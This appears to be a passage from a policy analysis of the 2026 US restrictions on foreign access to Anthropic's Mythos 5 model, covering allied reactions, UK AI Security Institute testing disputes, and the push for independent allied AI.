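SK Telecom's part in the decision is less clear. The *Washington Post* reported that the government acted after reviewing a list of 111 organisations due to get Mythos 5, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. *Wired*'s sources said that two separate events, the dispute over SK Telecom and then Amazon's warning, together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the technology. But the formal demand did not mention SK Telecom, according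 to Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, and nobody reported that the company had leaked anything.

A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy if the bypass was the main worry, because an American criminal could have used the same trick, and a Chinese intelligence officer could have opened an account under a false name, as thousands of distillers had done. Anthropic also had bad relations with the government for other reasons, as the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the two were fighting over this in court. Treating the directive purely as a judgement about how far the United States could trust its allies would therefore be a mistake.

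### Reopening to Americans first

The G7 summit at Évian began three days after the shutdown. At the opening dinner, Lutnick and representatives of several countries discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A diplomat said the trusted partners could be either countries or companies. The lunch at which Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition took place two days after the dinner.

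The United States could approve access by country or by company. If it approved South Korea as a whole, SK Telecom would get access along with everyone else in the country. If it approved companies one at a time, a well-protected bank in a less trusted country might qualify, but each ally would have to wait while American officials examined its firms. The AUKUS exemption combines the two by covering only approved companies in approved countries. That seems the better model, though Australia and Britain had to negotiate for years and change their laws to get it.

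On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners, all of them American, to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model again, while the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency could not. This makes some security sense, because the bank can supervise its engineer and the US government can supervise the bank.

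The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman wrote that the company thought the process was not quite optimal.

On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

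Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not return to allies as quickly. Anthropic was still working with the government on when to give access to a broader group that would include international partners.

### What allies asked for

The cut-off was awkward for governments that had just begun to rely on the model. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the union lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The controls were in force on 22 June, and four of the Five Eyes governments could not give their staff the American models best suited to cyber defence. That day, the heads of the five countries' cybersecurity agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was making cyberattacks faster,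 larger and more sophisticated, and urged defenders to act swiftly.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch", a term European commentators had already used for the F-35. It fits the models better than the jet, because access to a hosted model can end immediately.

The complaints continued as President Trump went to NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington's changes of direction had frustrated allies, but that the official programme would barely mention the subject. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber issues, argued that any capability available to adversaries is also available to allies if they move first. Moving first requires allies to get the model before their adversaries have something similar.

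The European Commission wanted to negotiate its way back into Project Glasswing. Meanwhile, it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, asked for trusted partners to have a say in how the United States controlled such technology, so that they could apply similar standards instead of having decisions imposed on them. This goes further than asking for access, because it would give foreign governments influence over which countries the United States admitted.

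The security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to working with industry on shared priorities, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, and shared lessons from exercises in which officials rehearsed an AI emergency.

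The ministers did not define "timely" or promise any country access to a particular model. Still, the United States had agreed in principle that its four closest intelligence partners should not have to wait too long for access. Agreeing on which models need scrutiny would also let allies predict which releases the United States might restrict.

### Who tests new models first

Within a month, the United States was asking companies to delay Britain's access to their models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before their release. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 when the company released that model around the start of September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the model as limited to vetted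 partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, and Anthropic specified that all of these partners were American organisations.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

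Even if it leaked nothing to China, a partner with Mythos could find flaws in American systems. In a government test, the model found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. Britain is an unlikely attacker, but once British testers know of a flaw, a spy or intruder in Britain might learn of it too. Testing at home first would let the United States repair the worst flaws before anyone abroad could find them.

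Allies have the same reason to worry about the United States. According to Stanciuc, American agencies had been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. Whoever receives a model first can search everyone else's systems while the others wait for access. The NSA has spied on allies before, so a British or German official might reasonably want that wait to be short.

Delaying British tests also has a drawback for the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. A weakness in a model's safeguards is easier to deal with before release than after, as Anthropic discovered in June. If American agencies test first, the companies can still benefit from British tests, but only when there is time for both before release.

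Britain could do little about the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation. A British law requiring access would be of limited help, because an American company facing opposite demands from London and Washington would probably obey Washington.

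On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal restored the old voluntary arrangement but gave Britain no new right to test models.

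Anthropic had meanwhile been widening access in other ways. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic made Mythos 5's security abilities available through cybersecurity companies' products. On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which now include Mythos 5.1. Project Glasswing's members moved to the level called Specialized Access.

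By December 2026, Anthropic had released *Claude Fable 5.2* to the public but still restricted Mythos to users it had approved. British testers could receive new models early if the companies agreed. No treaty guaranteed any ally access, and the Commerce Department could restore the June controls with another letter.

### How much allies needed the model

The case for admitting allies depends on how soon attackers will have similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

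If defenders have a head start of four to seven months, the 18-day cut-off used up 9% to 15% of it. Allied organisations waiting for Mythos lost more of it. A German power company that waited until October would have started looking for flaws at about the time attackers could download a model as good as the one Anthropic had announced in April.

The argument that Mythos was not uniquely good weakens both sides' cases. If other public models could find the same flaws, the directive denied attackers very little, but the allies also lost less than they claimed, because they could have used those models instead. The European Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber throughout July. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present Mythos as both indispensable and safe to share, since it planned to charge partners to use the model, at a rate five times higher for its answers than for the text they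 sent it.

Allies get some of the benefit of American frontier models without having access to them. When an American partner repairs a flaw in Linux or Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including users in Japan and Estonia. The United States could also search widely used software for flaws itself and send the repairs abroad, much as UKUSA's members share intelligence without sharing all of their methods.

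This would not help much with software that only one country uses. A Dutch water authority may have control systems that no American company has seen. Either its own engineers use the model, or it gives its code to Americans and trusts them not to exploit what they find. Most governments would much prefer to have their own engineers use the model, which is also safer for them.

Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing software flaws now takes longer than finding them, so a partner with few engineers may end up with a long list of unrepaired flaws in its systems. An intruder who stole the list would not need Mythos to find them. Before admitting an organisation, a coalition should therefore ask how quickly the organisation can repair flaws, as well as how well it protects its Mythos account.

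However, every partner adds accounts and contractors through which access could leak. If each organisation had a hypothetical 1% annual risk of a leak, 200 organisations would have an expected two leaks a year. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. At the same rate, 100,000 organisations would have an expected 1,000 leaks a year. At that size, choosing members carefully cannot keep outsiders away from the model. Its maker would have to limit what each user can do and detect misuse quickly, which is presumably why Anthropic now offers different levels of access.

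The balance of benefit and risk looks better for a few hundred well-chosen users. The only unauthorised access reported in April came through Anthropic's own contractor, let outsiders use the model and led to no known attack. Admitting a Japanese hospital or a French phone company would have increased the risk of similar leaks but would not have put the model's weights in Japan or France. Attackers were expected to get comparable tools within months. Removing one member over a specific concern, as the White House first did with SK Telecom, also did far less harm than shutting out all of them.

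### The push towards allied models

The June cut-off gave allies another reason to build their own AI. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects to build national AI capacity, in 46 countries. Most of these must have begun before June, so the count mainly reflects countries that already wanted alternatives and doesn't measure the directive's effect.

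Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked surveillance documents in 2013, compares the episode with the reaction to those leaks. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later published much more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners. Even so, Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry fears the harm from the directive will also outlast it.

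A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from such a policy, but the description fits what several governments were doing. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same month that it lost access to Mythos.

Few allies have the computing power to build a rival to Mythos soon. For many, the most practical protection against another cut-off is a model that anyone can download. Britain's institute tested two such models, both Chinese. Either would be some months behind the American frontier, but an ally could run it on its own machines, and the US government could not switch it off.
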